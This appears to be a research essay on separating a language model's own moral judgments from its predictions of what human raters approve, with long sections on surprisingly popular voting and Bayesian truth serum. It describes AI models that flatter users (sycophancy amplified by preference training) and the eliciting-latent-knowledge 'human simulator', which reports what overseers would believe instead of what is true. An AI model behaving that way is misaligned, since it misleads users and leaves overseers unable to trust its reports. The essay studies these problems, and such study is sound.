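# Separating a Model's Own Moral Verdict from Its Forecast of Human Verdicts

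## Why agreement with human raters cannot show what a model itself judges

Researchers usually check a large language model's answers to moral questions by comparing them with people's answers. But the model learns from text that people wrote and, later in training, from people's judgments of its output, so a match has two possible explanations. The model may respond to whatever makes an act right or wrong, or it may predict what its human judges would approve and present that prediction as a moral view. One proposal for telling these apart is to ask the model what is right in a given case, ask it separately how a named group of people would answer, and study the difference between the two replies. The idea comes from surprisingly popular voting, which pools opinions by picking the answer that is more popular than people predict.

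### One case, two explanations

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) asked US adults from an online panel to rate how ethical it is for Person X to close the elevator door before an elderly neighbour can get in. On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), their mean rating was −2.36. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the same item ten times and averaged −3.47. The model and the human raters agree that Person X did something wrong.

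Two different kinds of model could give this answer. A *mirror* is a model whose verdicts are predictions of what some group of evaluators would approve. It outputs "wrong" because it predicts that most people dislike seeing a door shut on an old neighbour. A *tracker* is a model whose verdicts respond to the considerations that make an act right or wrong, whatever its evaluators would say. It also outputs "wrong", but because Person X saved a few seconds at the neighbour's expense. More items of this kind will not distinguish the two, because a good mirror and a good tracker give the same verdict wherever the evaluators are right.

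The *raters* are a named group of people whose moral judgments were, or could have been, used to train or score the model. The model's *own verdict* is its answer when asked what is right, with no mention of what others think. Its *rater forecast* is the share of the raters it predicts would give each verdict. The *gap* is the difference between the two on the same case and the same scale. If a model puts 0.9 on "wrong" and forecasts that 60 per cent of the raters will call the act wrong, the gap is 0.3.

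The 1.11 points between −3.47 and −2.36 are not a gap in this sense. They separate the model's verdict from what people actually said, and a mirror that forecasts badly will also miss what people actually said. Disagreement with raters is therefore no better a sign of independent judgment than agreement is a sign of imitation. The same study shows how murky disagreement can be. Schröder and colleagues rewrote 30 items so that most of the words stayed and the meaning changed:

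| Act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbour | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| Closing the elevator door on an elderly mosquito | +1.22 | −3.28 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | −2.78 | −3.96 |
| Setting traps to kill rats | +1.24 | −1.59 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | +2.60 | +3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | +3.81 |

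On the original wordings the correlation between GPT-4o-mini and the human means was 0.99. On the rewritten ones it fell to 0.53. The mosquito answer is a poor forecast of these people, and it is hard to credit as a moral insight either; the likeliest story is that the rating followed the familiar sentence. The rats are a different matter. Plenty of thoughtful people think that killing rats is bad, so −1.59 could be a moral view that the panel happens not to share. From the numbers alone nobody can say which it is. (The prompt also gave the models example scenarios with ratings attached, which may have pulled them towards imitation. All four models in the study are old by now, and a current one may well handle the mosquito.)

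A model can also agree with people about someone's character while attributing different motives to that person. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models with two human samples on a physician who either stays silent about fraudulent billing or reports it. In the main comparison, reporting raised people's rating of the physician's character by 1.23 points on a six-point scale, and it raised every model's rating too. But people did not see the whistleblower as more eager to help others (a change of −0.01), while every model did, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also saw more hostility in the whistleblower, and the models mostly did not. Wu and Dreher note that each response produced motive and character ratings together, so the results cannot show how a model arrived at either.

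### How raters' judgments enter training

The worry about mirrors would be idle if training gave models no reason to predict their evaluators. It does, by at least three routes.

The plainest way to train a model on human verdicts is with labelled examples. Delphi, an early research model for moral questions, was trained on 1.75 million human moral judgments, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). This kind of training rewards matching the label, so when the crowd is wrong, a model that copies the mistake scores better than one that avoids it. The survey also reports the criticism that Delphi's makers presented a summary of what some people think as a future source of moral judgment.

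Preference ratings work less directly. People see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers then fit a numerical reward $r$ to the choices. In the Bradley-Terry model, the usual choice, the probability that a rater prefers reply $y$ to reply $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A second stage adjusts the model to earn more reward without straying too far from where it began. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal solution of that stage, which reweights the starting model's replies:

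$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes. Suppose a model starts out giving verdicts A and B equally often, and 73 per cent of raters prefer the reply with verdict A. The fitted reward for A is then about 1 higher than for B, since $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. With $\beta = 1$ the trained model gives verdict A 73 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 3$ it does so 95 per cent of the time. A three-quarters majority has turned into near-unanimity, and at no step did anything in the calculation depend on whether A is right.

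Shapira and colleagues use this framework to explain sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied belief even against the facts. They prove that training increases a trait exactly when the trait correlates positively with the exponential weight $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting model's replies. If raters favour replies that affirm the user's stance, the learned reward is higher for agreement, and optimisation can then amplify agreement. The theorem holds for any trait, so it also covers giving the verdict most raters hold. They contrast this with tasks where a proof checker or a software test supplies the reward and can track correctness directly, but ethics has no such checker.

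Adding more raters does not necessarily fix this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, and that quality control based on their agreement will not filter it out.

Written principles are the third route. Anthropic describes the constitution it wrote for its Claude models as "a crucial part of our model training process". Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses it to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. The constitution aims for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", which describes something like a tracker. But a ranking rewards whatever the ranker thinks fits the text, so even though the raters have changed, a model could still do well by predicting their judgments.

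None of this proves that any given model is a mirror, since a tracker also earns high reward wherever the raters judge well. But each time the raters make a mistake, a tracker loses reward that a mirror would keep.

### Sums, and the missing answer key

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that predicting moral verdicts is a different task from moral reasoning, and that most tests of models do not distinguish between the two. They compare this to mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would not be competent, because it would reproduce common errors such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. If most people in the target group answered that 6 divided by one half is 3, the system would also give 3 instead of the correct answer, 12.

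The analogy is good, but anyone can expose the arithmetic mirror by checking the sum, and ethics has no equivalent check. For moral cases the raters' labels are often the only answer key, and even critics of relying on raters end up doing so. Kilov and colleagues had six models and some members of the public work through 12 published moral scenarios, identifying the features that matter, weighing them and drawing a conclusion. They then asked 590 people which answers were better, and these people rated no model worse than the public on any dimension. In a second experiment, with 12 new scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant ones, 586 people judged three of the six models worse than the public at finding what mattered. These people also rated professional moral philosophers no higher than the public. A test that relies on raters cannot show whether the philosophers really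 were no better or whether lay assessors cannot recognise better moral reasoning when they see it.

The models in those experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) has since concluded from another dataset, MoReBench, that models are significantly more capable at moral reasoning than people had believed. But a more capable model can also be better at predicting human verdicts, so its agreement with human raters still doesn't show what the model itself judges.

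Evaluations of language models' ethical competence often rely on human answers. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on such evaluations, from 2020 to mid-2025. All but one tested verdicts. Fifty-two (75 per cent) scored the model against a reference standard, ranging from crowd workers' labels to expert judgments. Only 10 (15 per cent) assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning that sensible people could accept it even if it did not match a particular reference. Thirty-three papers had models justify their verdicts, but none of the 69 investigated whether the verdict actually rested on the justification.

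That last figure matters most here because it is the closest any of these papers could have come to separating a mirror from a tracker. Snoswell and colleagues argue more broadly that, outside extreme cases, there is no ground truth to score against, because reasonable people disagree, different ways of adding up their judgments give different results, and the aggregate can be inconsistent even when each person is consistent. They would rather ask whether a model's verdicts stay within reasonable bounds, come with adequate reasons and hold steady across similar cases. That is probably a better test of whether a model is safe to take advice from, but it does not identify a mirror, because a mirror of reasonable people would mostly pass. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) describes a related difficulty, the facsimile problem: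 a model may imitate reasoning without understanding it.

### An older version of the problem

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same ambiguity for questions of fact, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a series of actions. Some actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the footage looks normal. The predictor's internal state must somehow reflect the tampering, or it could not forecast the footage so well. So the designers add a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence.

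Two reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's state into human terms and reports what a person should believe. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. They give identical answers on every training case, so training does not obviously favour the honest one. Their answers differ only when a person would not notice the tampering, which is when the answer matters. If the people who label the data ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake.

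Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, later ran a prize contest for solutions. One family of proposals would reward reporters whose answers vary more, on the assumption that a human simulator ignores much of the information in the predictor's state. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a human simulator uses that state as a source of random numbers to pick a story consistent with the footage, so its answers can vary as much as anyone likes.

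A mirror is a human simulator for moral questions, and the moral version of the problem is harder. Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose facts that are "not philosophically fraught". The diamond is either there or not, and there is a strong argument that the predictor's state contains the answer, because its forecasts depend on it. In ethics, neither premise can be assumed. A model could predict everything people write about right and wrong while containing no information beyond what they write. Looking inside the model doesn't settle the question quickly either. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) warns that a component that shifts a moral answer may respond to moral content, to norms of any kind (such as etiquette), or merely to a cue word.

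### Two questions, and what "better" means

Asking a model for both its own verdict and its forecast of the raters' verdict is an attempt to detect the difference from outside. The first question is whether the two can be elicited separately. If the model derives one from the other, or if both shift with the phrasing of the prompt, the gap between them measures nothing of interest. Only if they can be elicited separately is it worth asking whether a reliable gap reflects the model's own judgment. The gap might come from a consideration the raters missed, or from the model predicting the verdict of someone else, such as an imagined wiser evaluator.

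A gap between a model's verdicts and the raters' would show something beyond the raters, in the relevant sense, only if the model's verdicts were better, and philosophers disagree about what "better" could mean. Moral realists hold that moral claims are true or false independently of anyone's opinion, so a better verdict is one closer to the truth. Others appeal to idealised reflection, on which a better verdict is closer to what the raters themselves would conclude with more information, more time and fewer inconsistencies. Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of the realist's kind but can still rank verdicts by standards they accept, such as fit with their other commitments.

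People rated killing rats with traps at +1.24, while GPT-4o-mini rated it at −1.59. Each view of moral truth raises a different question about this disagreement. A realist wants to know whether killing the rats is wrong, and needs evidence other than the same panel's ratings to answer that. On the idealised view, the question is whether those people would still say +1.24 after learning what a trap does to a rat and thinking it over, which researchers could at least begin to test. An anti-realist might ask whether +1.24 for rats is consistent with the same panel's −2.78 for stray cats.

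## Surprisingly popular voting: choosing the answer more popular than people predict

Surprisingly popular voting comes from research on questions whose answers can be looked up, such as the names of state capitals, so its successes and failures are easy to count. Moral questions, such as whether killing rats is wrong, can't be checked this way. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask every respondent which answer is right and what percentage of the other respondents will give each answer. This forecast of how others will answer the same question is a *meta-prediction*. They average the forecasts and pick the answer whose share of the vote is higher than its average forecast, which they call the *surprisingly popular answer*. It is often the majority's answer, but sometimes only a minority gave it.

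### Why voting fails on Philadelphia

The main example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" The capital is Harrisburg, but most respondents said yes. They probably knew Philadelphia as a big, historic city in Pennsylvania and knew of no reason to doubt that it was the capital, while many of those who said no had heard of Harrisburg. A majority vote gives both groups' answers the same weight. Polling more people doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong majority.

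The usual fix is to weight each vote by the voter's confidence. This works only if the people who are right are much more confident than the people who are wrong, and on this question the two sides were about equally confident.

But people who said yes predicted that almost everyone would agree with them, while people who said no predicted that most others would disagree. Both groups therefore expected a large yes vote. The actual yes vote fell short of the average prediction, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer. For Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina, the yes vote exceeded the average prediction, so the rule kept the majority's answer. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) gives the figures for another question in the same data, whether Seattle is the capital of Washington. On average, people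 predicted that 89 per cent would say yes, but only 68 per cent did, so the rule correctly picked "no".

Prelec put the idea loosely when he told MIT News, in *Better wisdom from crowds*, that "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention". The method chooses their answer only if more people give it than the crowd as a whole predicted.

### A worked example

Suppose common knowledge about Pennsylvania makes it 60 per cent likely that Philadelphia is the capital. If it is, 90 per cent of people will vote yes, compared with 60 per cent if it isn't. Everyone knows these three numbers, but nobody knows whether Philadelphia is the capital. Each person's only private evidence is their recollection, which leads them to vote yes or no.

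A person who leans towards yes treats that as weak evidence for yes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that yes is true rises from 0.6 to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.54}{0.78} \approx 0.69.$$

This person doesn't know whether the yes vote will be 90 or 60 per cent, so the best forecast is a weighted average, $0.69 \times 90 + 0.31 \times 60 \approx 81$ per cent. For a person who leans towards no, the probability of yes drops to $0.06/0.22 \approx 0.27$, and the same calculation gives a forecast of about 68 per cent, so even the no voters expect a clear majority for yes.

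If the correct answer is no, 60 per cent of the crowd forecast 81 per cent and the other 40 per cent forecast 68, for an average of about 76. If the correct answer is yes, 90 per cent forecast 81 and the other 10 per cent forecast 68, for an average of about 80.

| | If yes is true | If yes is false |
|---|---|---|
| Actual yes vote | 90% | 60% |
| Average forecast of the yes vote | 80% | 76% |
| Majority vote picks | yes | yes |
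| Votes weighted by confidence pick | yes | yes |
| The more confident side says | no | no |
| Surprisingly popular answer | yes | no |

Every method except the last picks the same answer whatever the truth is, so each of them is wrong in one of the two worlds. (The no voters are the more confident side in both worlds, at 73 per cent against 69.)

An outsider who knew in advance that the yes vote would be either 90 or 60 per cent, depending on the correct answer, could work out that answer from the votes alone. Outsiders usually don't know what the vote would be in either case, but respondents do, at least in the model, and their forecasts provide a benchmark to compare the vote with.

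Prelec and colleagues prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can always identify the right answer. They construct idealised versions of the Philadelphia and Columbia questions. In both, two thirds of people vote yes, every yes voter is 2/3 confident and every no voter is 5/6 confident. The right answer is no for Philadelphia and yes for Columbia, but a method that looks only at votes and confidence has to treat the two questions alike, so it gets one of them wrong. The questions differ in how people would have voted if the opposite answer had been true. In that case, 20/21 would have said yes to Philadelphia and only 1/6 to Columbia. People's forecasts of the vote depend on these fractions, so the average forecast of the yes vote is 81 per cent for Philadelphia and 42 per cent for Columbia, against an actual 67 per cent for both.

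### The proof for two answers

The argument relies on only two facts: an answer gets more votes in the world where it is correct, and every forecast is an average over the two worlds.

Call the share of people who vote for the correct answer $a$, and call the share who would have voted for that same answer had it been wrong $b$. People vote for an answer when the probability they give it passes some cutoff, such as one half. So the people who vote for it think it more likely than the people who don't. The prior probability $p$ is an average over both groups, so it lies below $s$, the probability that the answer is correct given that a randomly chosen person votes for it. Bayes' rule links these quantities:

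$$\frac{a}{b} = \frac{s/(1-s)}{p/(1-p)}.$$

Since $s$ is greater than $p$, the right-hand side is greater than 1, so $a > b$. In the example where yes is true, $s$ is 0.69 and $p$ is 0.6. The corresponding odds are 2.25 and 1.5, and their ratio is 1.5, which matches 90 divided by 60.

Now take a respondent who gives the correct answer a probability of $q$. This person forecasts its vote share as

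$$q\,a + (1-q)\,b = a - (1-q)(a-b).$$

A respondent's forecast can't exceed $a$, and equals $a$ only if the respondent is certain of the correct answer. Prelec and colleagues assume that not everyone votes for the correct answer, so some people are in doubt and the average forecast falls below $a$. The correct answer therefore gets more votes than predicted. With two answers, the shares add up to 100 per cent, so the wrong answer gets fewer votes than predicted.

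### What the proof assumes

The most demanding assumption is that respondents share the same prior and know how the vote would divide in each possible world, so the only thing they don't know is which world they are in. A respondent who has never heard of Harrisburg is unlikely to know that much.

The model also assumes that people's private evidence is independent once the truth is fixed. This fails when friends share what they know, or when strangers have all read the same mistaken article. The crowd has to be very large (the proof uses an infinite one) so that chance doesn't distort the vote shares. People also have to report honestly. Someone who wants an option to win could forecast a low vote for it, making its actual vote look surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest deterring this with Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule that rewards accurate forecasts and answers that prove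 more common than predicted.

Some departures from the ideal do little harm. Respondents might skip the averaging and forecast the vote in the world they think more likely. In the example, yes voters would then forecast a 90 percent yes vote and no voters 60 percent. The average forecast would be 78 percent against an actual 60 if yes is false, and 87 percent against an actual 90 if yes is true. The rule still works, but its margin when yes is true shrinks to 3 points. If people have no idea what others think and all forecast an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is just the majority answer, as the economist Aurelien Baillon pointed out to MIT News. A shared bias is more dangerous. With the original forecasts, a crowd that overestimated the yes vote by 11 points would reject yes even when it was true.

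Even a perfect crowd can only give the answer that best fits its evidence. If that evidence is misleading, the rule can select a wrong answer even when all its assumptions hold. Prelec and colleagues therefore recommend that some questions ask what is more likely "given current evidence".

### More than two answers

With three or more answers, the correct one still beats its forecast under a similar voting rule, but a wrong answer may beat its forecast too. Prelec and colleagues therefore replace the simple comparison with a score. Let $f_k$ be the share of people who vote for answer $k$, and $g(i \mid k)$ the share that those people forecast, on average, for answer $i$. The score of answer $k$ is

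$$V(k) = f_k \sum_i \frac{g(i \mid k)}{g(k \mid i)}.$$

An answer scores well if its supporters expect many people to choose the alternatives while supporters of the alternatives expect few people to choose it. In the Philadelphia example, when "yes" is false, "no" scores 1.82 and "yes" scores 0.77. When "yes" is true, "no" scores 0.45 and "yes" scores 1.15.

The correct answer gets the highest score if, in addition, the people who vote for each answer give it a higher probability than anyone else does. This condition can fail. Suppose A's voters give A a probability of 0.40, while B's voters give B 0.55 and A 0.45. If A is correct, B's voters are the best informed, and the wrong answer gets the highest score.

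The number of forecasts also grows quickly. Four items have 24 possible rankings, and few people can say what share of a crowd will choose each one. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, ask people to predict only the top item or the ranking that others will choose, then apply the two-answer rule to each pair of items. In a test with 720 people who ranked places, films and paintings, this method beat conventional voting rules that ignore forecasts. Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, had already extended the approach to lists of 36 items by showing each person five at a time.

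### The 2017 tests

Prelec and colleagues tried the rule on 490 items in four domains:

| Domain | Respondents | Items | Errors compared with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 51 MIT business students, 32 Princeton students, 33 people at MIT | 50 statements for each group | 48% fewer |
| General knowledge | 39 online workers | 80 statements | 14% fewer |
| Skin lesions | 25 dermatologists | 80 images | not given separately |
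| Art prices | 20 MIT graduate students, 20 art professionals | 90 works for each group | not given separately |

Over all the items, the rule made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting, so a crowd that made 100 mistakes by voting would make about 79 with the rule. On the items where respondents had also rated their confidence, the rule made 35.8 per cent fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2 per cent fewer than confidence-weighted voting. It also made 22.2 per cent fewer than picking the side with the higher average confidence, but that difference could be due to chance. Prelec and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the truth beyond what chance would produce. The rule had the highest kappa in every study, including the lesion and art studies.

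The size of these gains depends on the questions. Every capitals statement named the state's most populous city, which tempts people to guess from size. Prelec and colleagues chose the general knowledge statements from a larger pool so that the majority had been wrong on about half of them in pilot surveys. On an ordinary quiz, where the majority is usually right, the rule would have less to correct.

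General knowledge showed the smaller gain of the two domains with separate figures, and the forecasts help explain why. The average forecast fell between 40 and 60 per cent on 81 per cent of those items, compared with 22 per cent of items in the other studies. Forecasts that close to an even split give the rule few chances to overturn a majority. In the capitals studies, people's forecasts were more definite and were influenced by their own answers, as the model predicts. People who called a statement true expected 73 per cent of others to call it true, while those who called it false expected 49 per cent to do so.

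The art studies show a different way for a majority to go wrong. Respondents placed each work in one of four price ranges, and the studies tested whether they could tell if it was worth more than $30,000. Most works aren't, so it is sensible for someone who doesn't recognise a painting to guess low. But a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The average professional had a 30 per cent chance of calling a $100,000 work expensive, while the majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a verdict of "expensive" from 50 per cent to about 25 per cent.

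"Correct" meant different things in these domains. All the lesions had been biopsied, so the dermatologists' answers could be compared with a laboratory finding independent of the panel's opinions. For art, the standard was the market price, which depends on what buyers will pay. Prelec and colleagues don't explain how they established the prices, and Lee and colleagues consider the argument that a work has no such value until an auction or some other valuation creates it. The art studies therefore tested whether a panel could estimate market prices, not whether it could recognise good art.

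Respondents also gave each work a thumbs up or down and guessed how others would respond, which comes closer to a value judgment. The paper leaves those answers out. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the rule for panel decisions about artistic merit and for legal disputes, but none of the 490 items was of either kind.

### Smaller gains in other hands

Lee and colleagues tested whether the rule works when the right answer doesn't exist yet. Each week of the 2017–18 National Football League (NFL) season, they asked 100 online workers to predict the winner of every game, rate their confidence and estimate how many others would agree. Their main analysis used only the people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, about 18 a week. They first reported that the rule got 174 of 256 games right, slightly ahead of the majority vote's 172.5 (a tie counted as half). Another researcher then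 alerted them to errors, which they traced to a coding mistake. Lee, Danileiko and Vi's *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* lowers the rule's figure to 170, slightly behind the majority vote. With all the participants included, the rule did much worse.

In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) followed up with three preregistered studies of football, US elections and NBA basketball. They also gave everyone a knowledge test instead of relying on people's own claims to expertise.

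| Events | Respondents | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 NFL games, 2017–18 (Lee and colleagues, corrected) | Self-rated experts | 172.5 | 170 |
| 216 NFL games, 2018 | All students | 116.5 | 111 |
| 216 NFL games, 2018 | High scorers on the test | 127.5 | 130 |
| 110 US election races, 2018 | All online workers | 87 | 88 |
| 110 US election races, 2018 | Self-rated experts | 85 | 79 |
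| 110 US election races, 2018 | High scorers on the test | 87.5 | 91 |
| 465 NBA games, 2019 | Mostly basketball and betting enthusiasts | 306.5 | 313 |

The rule did better wherever respondents had demonstrated knowledge, but only by 1 to 3 percentage points. Rutchick and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and the basketball study somewhat exploratory, because they changed their plan partway through. Statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight beat the rule in all three studies.

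The results are probably weaker partly because nobody knows who will win a football game the way some people know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. At best, a few people have better-founded hunches, and the proof guarantees only the best answer that the crowd's evidence supports. Lee and colleagues' participants were also poor at forecasting how many others would agree with them, with a correlation of only about 0.3 between expected and actual agreement.

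The surprisingly popular rule is less reliable with small crowds because it ignores how far an answer's actual share of votes exceeds its predicted share. When the Cleveland Browns played the Pittsburgh Steelers, 22 per cent of the self-rated experts picked the Browns and the average forecast was 20 per cent. The Browns were therefore the surprisingly popular answer, but the Steelers won. With 18 respondents, a share of 22 per cent has a standard error of about 10 points, so the two-point difference may well have been noise.

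Small studies can also miss a real advantage. Prelec and colleagues simulated crowds of perfectly Bayesian respondents who were right 75 per cent of the time as individuals and 86 per cent by majority vote. In large crowds, the surprisingly popular rule was almost always right. Yet with 30 respondents and 50 questions, its advantage over majority voting was statistically significant in only about 40 per cent of the simulated studies.

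### Using forecasts to find experts

If the rule works by giving more influence to a knowledgeable minority, it might be better to identify its members directly. McCoy (2018), in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, built a statistical model that estimates each respondent's expertise from their votes and forecasts on many questions, without an answer key.

Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, do it within a single question. Each person gives a probability $P_i$ that a statement is true and a forecast $M_i$ of the average probability that others will give. The pooled estimate weights each person by the distance between the two:

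$$\hat{P} = \frac{\sum_i |P_i - M_i|\,P_i}{\sum_i |P_i - M_i|}.$$

The distance between a person's own estimate and the average they expect from others determines how much that person counts. Someone with no private information has no reason to differ from the expected average, while someone with strong private information has moved far from what everybody knows. Under the method's assumptions, the distance is proportional to how far a person's private evidence shifted them from the shared prior. It closely resembles the gap between an AI model's own verdict and its forecast of raters' verdicts, but has no sign, so the direction of a person's influence comes from their own estimate.

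In the Philadelphia example, people who vote no get about three and a half times the weight of people who vote yes. If the correct answer is no, the pooled probability of yes drops from 52 per cent under a plain average to 40 per cent, which correctly favours no. If the correct answer is yes, it drops from 65 to 57 per cent, which still favours yes but is further from the truth. Martinie and colleagues accept that the weighting can make the estimate worse on a particular question and claim an improvement only over many questions.

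They tested their method on 500 school science statements at five levels of difficulty, with 459 online workers each judging 100. They used the same formula to push both the method's estimates and the plain averages towards 0 or 1. On a scale where 100 is a perfect forecast, the method then scored 6.2 points higher than the average. It beat all the other methods they tried at every level except the easiest, where most respondents already knew the answers.

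## Bayesian truth serum: paying for honest answers that nobody can check

Methods that use people's forecasts of each other rely on people saying what they think. Some don't, because the honest answer is embarrassing or because they want to finish the survey quickly. When a question has a known answer, researchers can pay for correct replies, but nobody can look up whether a respondent thinks torture is sometimes permissible. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed *Bayesian truth serum*, a scoring rule for paying people to answer such questions honestly. It needs only the respondents' answers and their forecasts of how the group will answer.

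### The score

Respondents answer and forecast as in surprisingly popular voting. Let $\bar{x}_k$ be the actual share for answer $k$, $y_k$ this respondent's forecast of it, and $\bar{y}_k$ the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts. A respondent who picks answer $a$ scores

$$\underbrace{\log \frac{\bar{x}_a}{\bar{y}_a}}_{\text{information score}} + \;\alpha \underbrace{\sum_k \bar{x}_k \log \frac{y_k}{\bar{x}_k}}_{\text{prediction score}}.$$

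The information score is positive when the answer is more common than the group predicted. The prediction score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. The weight $\alpha$ can be any positive number, and when $\alpha = 1$ the group's scores add up to zero.

Suppose a large group answers the question "Is it wrong to kill rats with traps?" Everyone knows that the share who think it wrong is either 60 or 20 per cent, and that the two are equally likely. Ana thinks it is wrong. Her own opinion is evidence for the higher figure, and by Bayes' rule it raises that figure's probability from 0.5 to 0.75. She therefore forecasts that the share is $0.75 \times 60 + 0.25 \times 20 = 50$ per cent. Ben doesn't think it is wrong. For him the probability of the higher figure falls to one third, and he forecasts 33 per cent. Everyone else reasons like Ana or like Ben.

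If the true share is 60 per cent, the geometric mean forecast is $0.5^{0.6} \times 0.333^{0.4} \approx 0.43$ for "wrong" and 0.56 for "not wrong" (geometric means needn't add up to 1). With natural logarithms and $\alpha = 1$, the scores are:

| | Ana ("wrong") | Ben ("not wrong") |
|---|---|---|
| Share who gave this answer | 60% | 40% |
| Geometric mean forecast of that share | 43% | 56% |
| Information score | 0.34 | −0.34 |
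| Prediction score | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Total | 0.32 | −0.49 |

If the true share is 20 per cent, Ana scores −0.78 and Ben 0.20.

### Why honesty pays

Ana must answer before she knows which figure is true. If she says "wrong", her information score will be 0.34 with probability 0.75 and −0.59 with probability 0.25, which averages 0.11. If she lies and says "not wrong", the average is −0.19. Ben, using his own probabilities, expects 0.05 for honesty and −0.28 for lying. Neither can much affect their prediction score by lying about their opinion, because one answer barely changes the shares in a large group. So if everyone else is honest, both do best by being honest too, which makes honesty an equilibrium.

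The reason is that holding an opinion is evidence that it is common, and people who don't hold it lack that evidence. Ana expects half the group to agree with her. She also knows that those who disagree will make lower forecasts, which will bring down the group's average. So she expects her opinion to be more common than the group predicts. Psychologists have long observed that people overestimate how many others share their views, but the argument holds even if people are unbiased, because Ana's forecast follows from Bayes' rule.

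The general proof is short. Let $w$ stand for the true shares of all the opinions. A person with opinion $j$ forecasts $p(k \mid j)$ for answer $k$, and Bayes' rule gives $w_k / p(k \mid j) = p(w \mid j, k) / p(w \mid j)$. When everyone is honest, the information score for answer $k$ is therefore

$$\sum_j w_j \log \frac{p(w \mid j, k)}{p(w \mid j)}.$$

This measures how much a randomly chosen member of the group would improve their estimate of the true shares by learning that one more person holds opinion $k$. Ana's beliefs about the shares follow from her actual opinion. A logarithmic score is highest, on average, for the probabilities a person really holds, so she expects the highest score from reporting that opinion.

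*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists four conditions for Prelec's theorem: a common prior, opinions that are independent once the truth is fixed, a large group, and interchangeable respondents, so that it doesn't matter who holds which opinion. Surprisingly popular voting needs the first three too. Prelec's theorem also requires that different opinions lead to different beliefs about the group, or respondents would lose nothing by lying. The researcher doesn't need to know the prior, which is the main advance on earlier methods of this kind.

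Honesty is one of several equilibria. If everyone in the example said the opposite of what they thought, and adjusted their forecasts to match, every score would stay the same, because only the labels would have changed. A group could also agree to give one answer and forecast 100 per cent for it, but its information scores would be zero, compared with an average of 0.07 for honest people in the example. According to the theorem, no other equilibrium has a higher average information score than honesty. However, with $\alpha = 1$, the total scores average zero whatever the group does.

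### A sincere answer can be wrong

Bayesian truth serum pays people to report what they believe, whether or not it is true. In the Philadelphia example, a person who leans towards yes expects an information score of about 0.02 for saying yes and −0.32 for saying no, so someone with a false belief does best to report it. Even if most of the group shares that belief for bad reasons, those people still earn the most by answering honestly.

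The same holds for moral questions. A sincere racist maximises his expected score by giving racist answers. And if a mirror has beliefs at all, it is sincere when it reports its usual forecast of its evaluators' approval. The serum could at most reveal that a model's stated view differs from the one it holds, but it can't show where the model got its view.

### Tests with people

The most convincing results come from questions where researchers know what an honest group would say. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2013), Weaver and Prelec asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist. The score heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise these, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. Other researchers have since reported success with coin flips and dice rolls, where they can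 calculate roughly how many people should report each result.

In *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed over 2,000 psychologists about their own misconduct. Incentives for honesty increased admissions, especially of practices that respondents judged harder to defend. Nobody could check the admissions, but few psychologists have a reason to confess to something they didn't do.

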